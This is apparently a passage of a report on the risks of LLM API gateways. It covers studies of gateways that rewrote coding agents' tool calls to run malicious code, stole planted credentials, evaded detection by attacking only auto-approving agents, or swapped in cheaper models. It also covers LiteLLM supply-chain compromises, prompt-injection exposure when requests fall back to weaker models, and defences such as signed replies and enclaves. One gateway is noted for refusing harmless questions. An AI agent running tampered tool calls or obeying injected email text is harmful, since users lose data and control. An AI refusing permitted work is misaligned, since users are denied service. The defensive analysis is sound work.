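Liu, Shou and colleagues published tests of 428 gateways in *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026). They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and stores hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The researchers ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious activity. They also planted the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, along with credentials for Amazon's cloud service that would reveal a theft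 if anyone later used them.

| Result | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Someone used planted cloud credentials after they passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet after its key passed through | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. Two of the free gateways that injected code tried to avoid detection, and a short test would probably not have caught either. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran tool calls without asking for approval, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go.

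The sample was not random and came from the part of the market where problems are most likely. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) says the results don't carry over to established services or to gateways that companies run for themselves. It adds that where requests pass through several gateways, any of them could have leaked the planted credentials, so some of the 17 gateways in the table may have had honest operators.

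The rate was 3.6% among the paid gateways (1 of 28) and 2% among the free ones, but the paid group is too small to support a comparison. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true paid rate would run from about 0.1% to 18%.

An honest operator can also expose its users by passing their requests to a badly secured gateway. Liu and colleagues set up decoy gateways with weak security, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that other people's traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about 13 gigabytes of it, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so a dishonest operator could have changed a command and the user's computer would have run it. The operator of a decoy could have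 read retrieved mail as easily as these coding sessions.

### Twenty gateways with no confirmed injection

In November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published a more reassuring result in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Each had to have an English-language site, accept a credit card or PayPal, and require a deposit of no more than $15. They found candidates through web searches, community lists and chatbot recommendations, so this sample was not random either.

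They sent harmless questions about code and software installation, and screened 3,332 replies for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They checked the flagged replies by hand and confirmed no injections. If the replies were independent, the rate of injections this method would confirm is below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

Wu and colleagues found that four services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. Of the 30 such calls, 24 came from one service, and all 30 named a harmless dummy tool that the researchers had listed in the request. The official services never did this, and neither did the 19 gateways that the researchers retested 11 to 18 days later.

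The cause could have been the gateway, a fault in translating between formats, or the service behind the gateway. Whatever the cause, if an application disables sending for one step of a task, it should itself reject any tool call that tries to send during that step, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question, the official count was 36, while three gateways reported about 4,400. The gateways may have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens. For someone with a connected mailbox, hidden instructions would matter more than the bill, because a stranger would have written part of what the model reads before it opens any mail.

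### Model substitution

Wu and colleagues also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They chose questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, and calculated

accuracy gap = share correct through the official service − share correct through the gateway

Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, answering every question correctly through the official service but only 40.9% through one gateway. Seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price showed a detectable difference on at least one model, as did two of the other ten. The contrast between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Six gateways showed a difference in both rounds of testing.

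A gap does not prove that the gateway used another model, because added instructions or different settings could also lower the score. One gateway showed a gap only because many of its replies were refusals to answer harmless questions. A good score doesn't rule out substitution. In simulations, the test detected substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers were replaced with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and 77.7% of the time when half were. An undetected substitution can weaken a mail assistant's security as well as its answers, since some models resist prompt injection much better than others.

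### Why the two studies do not conflict

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the studies examined different gateways. Most of the gateways Liu and colleagues tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and nearly all were free. Wu and colleagues excluded services without an English-language site and those that accepted only cryptocurrency.

Chance could also explain the difference. Nine of Liu and colleagues' 428 gateways injected code, or 2.1%. If 20 gateways came from a population with that same rate, the chance that none of them would inject code is

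(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 65%

The tests also differed in which attacks they could trigger or detect. Wu and colleagues sent separate questions, ran none of the returned commands and planted no credentials. Their test would have missed a gateway that attacks only agents running commands without approval, or one that secretly copies passwords.

Neither study measured how often operators copy private text such as mail. Copying leaves the reply unchanged, so a customer can't detect it by examining replies. Planted credentials reveal a theft only if the thief tries to use them.

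### When the operator is honest but the software is not

A company can avoid dishonest operators by running its own gateway, but it then depends on the gateway's software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway program, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched the computer it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to a domain that did not belong to the project.

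Companies that installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying a known version were at risk. Those using the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, were not affected.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's system installed it without specifying a version. Trivy ran in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers apparently stole and used. Help Net Security instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a system installs a hostile package in place of the intended one, but LiteLLM's own account is better evidence. LiteLLM has since separated the stages of its release process and begun signing its Docker images.

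The project's account describes stolen credentials, not stolen customer requests. But the malicious code was in the gateway's server program, which handles requests in plain text. A stolen database password could also expose past requests if the company kept them in its logs.

Attackers have since exploited flaws in LiteLLM's own code. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a SQL injection flaw, the older type of flaw that gave prompt injection its name, in the code that checks customers' keys. It could let someone without a key reach the gateway's database. Attackers used it within days of its publication in April, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026). In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers had exploited another flaw, which let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's computer. In September, LiteLLM was again on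 the list of exploited software kept by the US agency CISA (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

Another flaw let any user with a valid key make the gateway send its provider keys to a server the user chose, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026). In a large company, that user could be any employee with access to the gateway.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or needed no key. Fixes to LiteLLM take effect only when each company installs them, unlike Microsoft's fixes to Copilot. When *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covered two more flaws in October, a fix for one had been available since April.

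On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published another compromised version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. This time the Docker images were affected too. *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they included images labelled "latest", so a company that had switched to Docker after the March attack could have installed the malicious version automatically. Staying on a version known to be safe would have avoided both compromised releases, but a company that never updates keeps the older flaws.

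### Checks, logs and signatures

The available defences differ mainly in whether they stop the operator from reading mail or only from changing tool calls.

| Defence | Stops reading | Stops changed tool calls | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the application | No | Some | Application developer |
| Logs | No | No, but they help an investigation | Application developer |
| Signed responses | No | Yes | Provider and application developer |
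| Attested enclave | Yes, except for sizes and timing | Yes | Gateway operator and application developer |

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested a check that blocked commands that contacted a website or installed a package outside an allowlist. The check stopped all 1,000 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. In a separate test, attackers who knew about the check got past it every time. A detector for unusual tool calls caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of disguised ones, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls.

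A similar check could limit who a mail assistant can write to. This would stop a gateway from forwarding mail to a stranger's address, but not from changing an invoice number in a reply to a permitted colleague. The check also couldn't detect a false summary.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested a defence in which a second model reviews tool calls. The second model was reached through the provider's official service so that the gateway couldn't interfere. Results varied greatly between reviewing models, and neither this defence nor the other one in the study was reliable enough. A log of requests and replies doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it can show which messages passed through a bad gateway.

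A provider could sign each reply cryptographically, and the application would check the signature before running a tool call. Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's name, the tool call and a one-time number from the request. The number would prevent a gateway from reusing an old reply, and the rest would prevent it from changing the tool call or passing off a cheaper model as an expensive one without detection. When they published, no major provider offered this. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that users, gateways and providers will adopt such measures only if each step benefits them, and demonstrates a version that works with LiteLLM. Signing replies can't keep mail private, because the gateway reads the mail before passing it to the provider.

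### AEGIS: a gateway that its operator cannot read

Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS (June 2026), keeps the text away from the operator by using a hardware enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program is running inside.

AEGIS puts only the part of the gateway that handles plain text in the enclave:

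1. The operator publishes that part's source code. The customer inspects the code, builds the program from it and saves the program's measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the customer's side checks the enclave's attestation. It sends nothing unless the measurement matches and the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.
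3. The operator's ordinary software checks the customer's gateway key and chooses a provider account. The enclave sends the request only to addresses written into the published code.
4. The enclave passes the request and the reply along unchanged, and gives the operator only usage figures such as token counts.

The customer has to do the check in the second step before sending the mail. Xie and colleagues note that some existing enclave gateways let customers check only afterwards, when a dishonest operator would already have the text.

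The privacy guarantee says how little the operator can learn. Suppose the operator knows that a customer sent one of two requests, b₀ or b₁, each equally likely, and tries to work out which. Let L stand for everything AEGIS leaves visible, such as message sizes, timing and token counts. If L(b₀) = L(b₁), then

|Pr(correct guess) − ½| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that the operator does no better than tossing a coin. Xie and colleagues prove that ε is at most the sum of an attacker's advantages in breaking the enclave's isolation, its correct execution, its attestation or either of the two encrypted connections. A separate proof covers changes to the text. The operator can make a request fail or cut a reply short, but can't make the application accept an altered reply as complete.

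Both proofs assume that the published program does only what it should. The program is 851 lines long, so a customer could realistically inspect it. When the researchers planted ten flaws in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but a malicious operator would try to hide a flaw better than researchers do in a test.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program took 3.7 milliseconds without the enclave, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, which an assistant might reach with large attachments. The model calls took about a second, so few users would notice the added delay.

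The guarantee has several limits:

- **The provider.** AEGIS assumes an honest provider, which still receives all the text. One of the three services the prototype could reach was OpenRouter, itself a gateway, so requests sent there would pass through another operator's hands in plain text.
- **Sizes and timing.** When a model sends its reply piece by piece, the sizes of the encrypted pieces can reveal the lengths of the tokens, and an observer can partly reconstruct the text from them. The gateway's operator is well placed to do this.
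- **The hardware.** Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which infer secrets from effects such as a processor's timing. Researchers have broken other enclaves in these ways.
- **Convenience.** AEGIS doesn't translate between providers' formats, so developers lose one of the main benefits of a gateway.

### Proving which route a request took

An AEGIS operator can still choose among the approved providers, and a company may have agreed to send its mail to only one of them. Wang and Tian's system lets the customer set the permitted routes in a contract that an enclave enforces:

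C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

R is the set of permitted routes, each specifying a provider, model, account and address. R₀ contains the routes on which a request may start. F lists the permitted switches between routes and the failures that justify them, k is the maximum number of attempts, and h is a fingerprint of the agreed price list. The operator has its own policy, and the enclave allows only what both documents permit.

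For example, a customer could require provider A for all mail and allow provider B only if A times out. A gateway that sent a request straight to B would violate the contract even though B is on the list, because B is not in R₀.

When the reply ends, the enclave signs a record of the route, the token counts the provider reported, the charge and a fingerprint of the whole reply. The application can check each of these against the contract. The charge is

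(pᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + p_c n_c + pₒ nₒ) / 1,000,000

where nᵢ is the number of input tokens, n_c the number of those the provider had cached from earlier requests, and nₒ the number of output tokens. The corresponding prices per million tokens are pᵢ, p_c and pₒ. Because the enclave builds the provider's request from the customer's own and takes the count from the provider, the operator could neither add hidden instructions nor inflate the count. Either of those could explain the extra tokens that Wu and colleagues found.

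In controlled tests of the software, the system added less than half a millisecond of delay at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves completed 30 live requests, which shows that the design works but not how it would handle a busy company's traffic. The signed record can't prove that the provider ran the model it named or counted the tokens correctly, because the enclave has only the provider's own report of both.

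## The risk that remains behind an honest gateway

Even if a gateway's operator is honest and nobody has broken into its systems, an assistant that uses several providers through it can be less safe than one that uses a single good model. A hostile email may reach the weakest model, and a copy of the owner's mail may go to the company that stores data the longest.

### Fallback to a weaker model

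Gateways can switch to another model when the usual one fails, which is called fallback. If a share f of requests falls back, and attacks succeed with probability p₁ on the usual model and p₂ on the fallback model, the average attack success rate is

(1 − f) p₁ + f p₂

On FrontierBreach, the benchmark of office tasks described earlier, attacks succeed 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro. If 90% of requests go to Gemini and 10% fall back to DeepSeek, the average success rate is about 7.3%, and about 70% of the successful attacks happen during fallback. If only 4.5% of requests fell back, they would still account for half of the successful attacks.

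The average matters little to a user whose assistant reads a hostile email during an outage, because the weaker model processes that email and the attack has a 51.4% chance of success.

PromptArmor measured the two rates, but the 7.3% is an average calculated from them. The calculation assumes that both models face attacks like those PromptArmor tested, that fallback is unrelated to whether a request contains an attack, and that one model handles each task from start to finish. It also applies rates for many kinds of attack, measured with every model at medium effort, to one company's assistant. If the errors for the two models are independent, the published margins of error alone put the average between about 5.2% and 9.4%.

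The assumption that one model handles each task is doubtful for agents, which call a model repeatedly. If a task takes eight calls and each independently has a 10% chance of falling back, the weaker model handles at least one call in 57% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁸). Real outages affect many calls in a row, so the share of such tasks would be lower on most days and close to 100% during an outage. FrontierBreach compares single models, so it can't show how much one call to a weaker model adds to the risk.

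Fallback can also depend on what a request contains. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic's safeguards can send questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's own test of Fable 5.1, a similar switch made no visible difference to the attack success rate. But with a much weaker fallback model, the average success rate could be badly wrong, because the text of an email might affect which model reads it.

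A better fallback model removes most of the added risk. Using GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 7.6%, lowers the average in the example from 7.3% to 2.9%. A company could also turn fallback off for mail and accept that some requests will fail. Wang and Tian's contracts allow this, since a customer can leave the list of permitted switches empty. Their system never switches models once a reply has begun.

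While the fallback model is in use, the application could also remove one of Willison's three ingredients by withholding every tool that can send data out and blocking external images and links in the model's replies.

### What format conversion can lose

The gateway converts requests for each provider, so a developer can write them in one format. The conversion has to preserve the labels on operator, user and tool text, because a wrong label could lead the assistant to treat a stranger's email as instructions from the user.

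Some features may have no exact equivalent in the fallback model. For example, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a feature that lets an application add system messages, which carry the operator's instructions, mid-conversation. If the fallback model doesn't support this, the gateway has to move the message, relabel it or leave it out. If the operator used the message to tell the model not to act on instructions in emails, leaving it out would remove that protection just as a weaker model took over.

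How much this matters in practice is unknown. Ye and colleagues found that four mid-sized models relied more on how text sounded than on its label, so a wrong label might affect them little. It could matter more to a model that has learned to rely on labels. A conversion fault may explain the disabled tool calls that Wu and colleagues received, but they did not test whether conversion makes prompt injection easier.

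A company could test this by sending the same harmless injections to one model both directly and through the gateway, then comparing the attack success rates. If it runs its own gateway, it can also record the converted request and check that no labels or instructions were lost.

Filters may change along with the model. Microsoft says that outside providers may have their own safety measures in addition to Microsoft's. Google Cloud says that when customers use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's, both Google and the model's provider run classifiers that search logged data for abuse. These classifiers look for customers who break the rules, so they may not catch a theft by prompt injection. A developer therefore has to check whether each provider's interface includes a filter for prompt injection.

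### One mailbox under several sets of terms

Fallback also gives the mail to another company. If a provider times out after receiving a request, the gateway sends the same text to the next provider, so both receive every email in the context.

The longest retention period matters more than the average. If a message could go to providers that keep text for 0, 30 or 90 days, its owner can't assume every copy is gone until 90 days have passed.

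When a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's own interface, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several providers, the processor is Amazon. Switching between the two puts the mail under different terms but should leave the model's resistance to injection much the same.

The table compares the terms for companies that build their own applications. The entries come from the current documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter, and from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and related pages. Zero data retention means a provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request, though each company makes exceptions.

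| Service | Usual retention | Use for training | Flagged text and human review | Region | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and until deletion for some features | Only if the customer opts in | Staff may review flagged text under a "Safety Retention" arrangement | Storage in ten regions, processing in three of them | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | No conversation text by default, but 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Only with permission | May keep flagged text for up to two years | Offers a data residency setting | By arrangement, with exceptions for some models and features |
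| Google Cloud | Limited periods, for purposes such as abuse monitoring | Only with permission | Authorised staff may assess flagged prompts | Abuse logs stay in the customer's chosen region | The customer has to take several steps |
| OpenRouter | None after processing under its zero-retention policy, unless the customer chooses storage; providers' terms also apply | The customer can exclude providers that may train on data | May keep suspected child sexual abuse material for human review | Routing within the EU or US on business plans | A setting for the account, a group of models, a key or one request |

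These entries leave out some important details. Anthropic says that it doesn't keep conversation text by default, but it labels 30-day retention "standard" in its settings, so a customer should check which applies to its organisation. OpenAI offers the United Kingdom as a region for storing data but not for processing it, so a British company's data may be processed elsewhere even if it is stored at home.

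Turning on zero retention at a gateway may not exclude every provider that keeps data. On OpenRouter's self-serve accounts, the setting still permits "Safety Retention" services unless the customer excludes them. These services may store text only to prevent abuse, but some store text that hasn't been flagged. Google has required this arrangement since 18 October 2026 for its models on Vertex, its cloud platform, and may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days. OpenRouter's enterprise accounts exclude these services by default.

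Zero retention often doesn't cover connectors and tools either. OpenRouter's setting excludes optional tools such as web search. Anthropic's arrangement excludes its feature for connecting to MCP servers, but Anthropic doesn't block requests that use the feature. A developer could therefore arrange zero retention, connect a mailbox through that feature and still have the data kept under Anthropic's ordinary policy.

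The terms also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, while OpenAI was testing a way to monitor safety without retaining data. Anthropic argued that it needed the records to detect attacks spread over several requests. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic later agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention after businesses objected.

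Two companies' descriptions of the same service can be hard to reconcile. To use certain models on Bedrock, a customer must choose a setting that instructs AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to keep data and share it with the model's provider. Anthropic says data kept for its Fable and Mythos models on Bedrock stays within Amazon's environment. Both descriptions can be true if the setting permits more sharing than currently happens, but the customer has still agreed to the broader terms.

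Zero retention reduces what someone could later steal from a provider. It doesn't stop an assistant from forwarding a private message, and it leaves investigators with fewer records if that happens.

### How Copilot gained a second provider

The companies handling a mailbox can change while the user's permissions stay the same, as happened with Microsoft's workplace Copilot. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customer data under Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers, but left them off in the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU) and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries. At the time, the models fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

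Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement applied to the new models, so customers did not need a separate contract with Anthropic. Microsoft says that data does not leave its control when it hosts a model itself. But Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, pointed out that using Claude still meant transferring data to Anthropic. It recommended that companies with concerns disable the Claude models until they had answers.

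Microsoft soon changed its defaults in the EU, EFTA and the UK, turning Claude on in some Office applications for organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, although the processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary. In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year.

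On 9 December 2026, Microsoft will turn Claude on in Copilot for EU and EFTA organisations that have not disabled it, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). In *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, Constantin (2026) reports the same change for UK organisations and adds that Anthropic will process their data in the United States. An administrator who never opens the setting will therefore accept a second provider by default.

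The terms are different for the Claude models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic itself stores data from these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover that data, according to documentation quoted by Topedia Blog. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported Microsoft's resistance to these terms in June. Both models are off by default everywhere, so an administrator has to accept the terms deliberately.

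These documents establish where the data goes and under which contract, but not whether adding Claude made Copilot easier or harder to attack. Benchmarks suggest that the choice of model affects how vulnerable an assistant is, but they did not test the models inside Copilot.

### Keys, logs and the case for a gateway

A gateway stores provider keys and any request logs in one place, so a break-in could expose data from every application that uses it. A stolen provider key might also give access to files or conversations stored with that provider. OpenAI, for example, keeps some of these until the customer deletes them.

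Connecting every application directly to the providers leaves the company with more provider keys to protect. If 20 applications each have their own keys for three providers, the company has 60 provider keys in 20 places. With a gateway, it has three provider keys in one place and 20 gateway keys. It can revoke one application's gateway key without affecting the others.

The trade-off is similar for logs. Suppose each of the 20 applications keeps its own log and has a 2% chance of a breach each year. On average, breaches expose 0.4 logs a year. If a better-protected gateway holds all the logs instead and has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average falls to 0.2, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 20 are exposed at once. These probabilities are invented, and the benefit disappears if the applications keep their own logs as well.

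A company may also be unable to delete central records early. OpenRouter doesn't delete activity logs on request, though these logs may not contain the text of prompts. A company should find out what a gateway records before connecting a mailbox to it.

The strongest argument for a gateway is that it can apply one policy to every provider. OpenRouter lets a company set different retention rules for different keys or employees, and those rules can tighten the account's settings but not loosen them. If OpenRouter can't establish a provider's policy, it assumes the provider keeps data and trains on it. LiveKit, which also passes requests to outside providers, says it accepts only those that keep no data. A small company would struggle to negotiate such terms with each provider itself.

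However, a gateway can only enforce rules using the information it has. When a customer connects its own private model service and declares that the service keeps no data, OpenRouter routes requests on that basis without independently checking the claim.

A gateway could also block emails to unapproved recipients no matter which model wrote the tool call, so the rule would still apply during fallback. It could also detect a pattern spread across requests to several providers, each of which sees only the requests it receives. But it would miss data that leaves by another route, such as a provider's own browsing tool.

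The evidence for these advantages is the gateway's position and the controls that vendors describe, not measured reductions in theft. To measure them, researchers could run the same attacks on the same models with and without the gateway's rules, including during fallback, and count the thefts and the ordinary tasks that fail. If a fallback model did badly, the company could remove it from all its applications with one change at the gateway.
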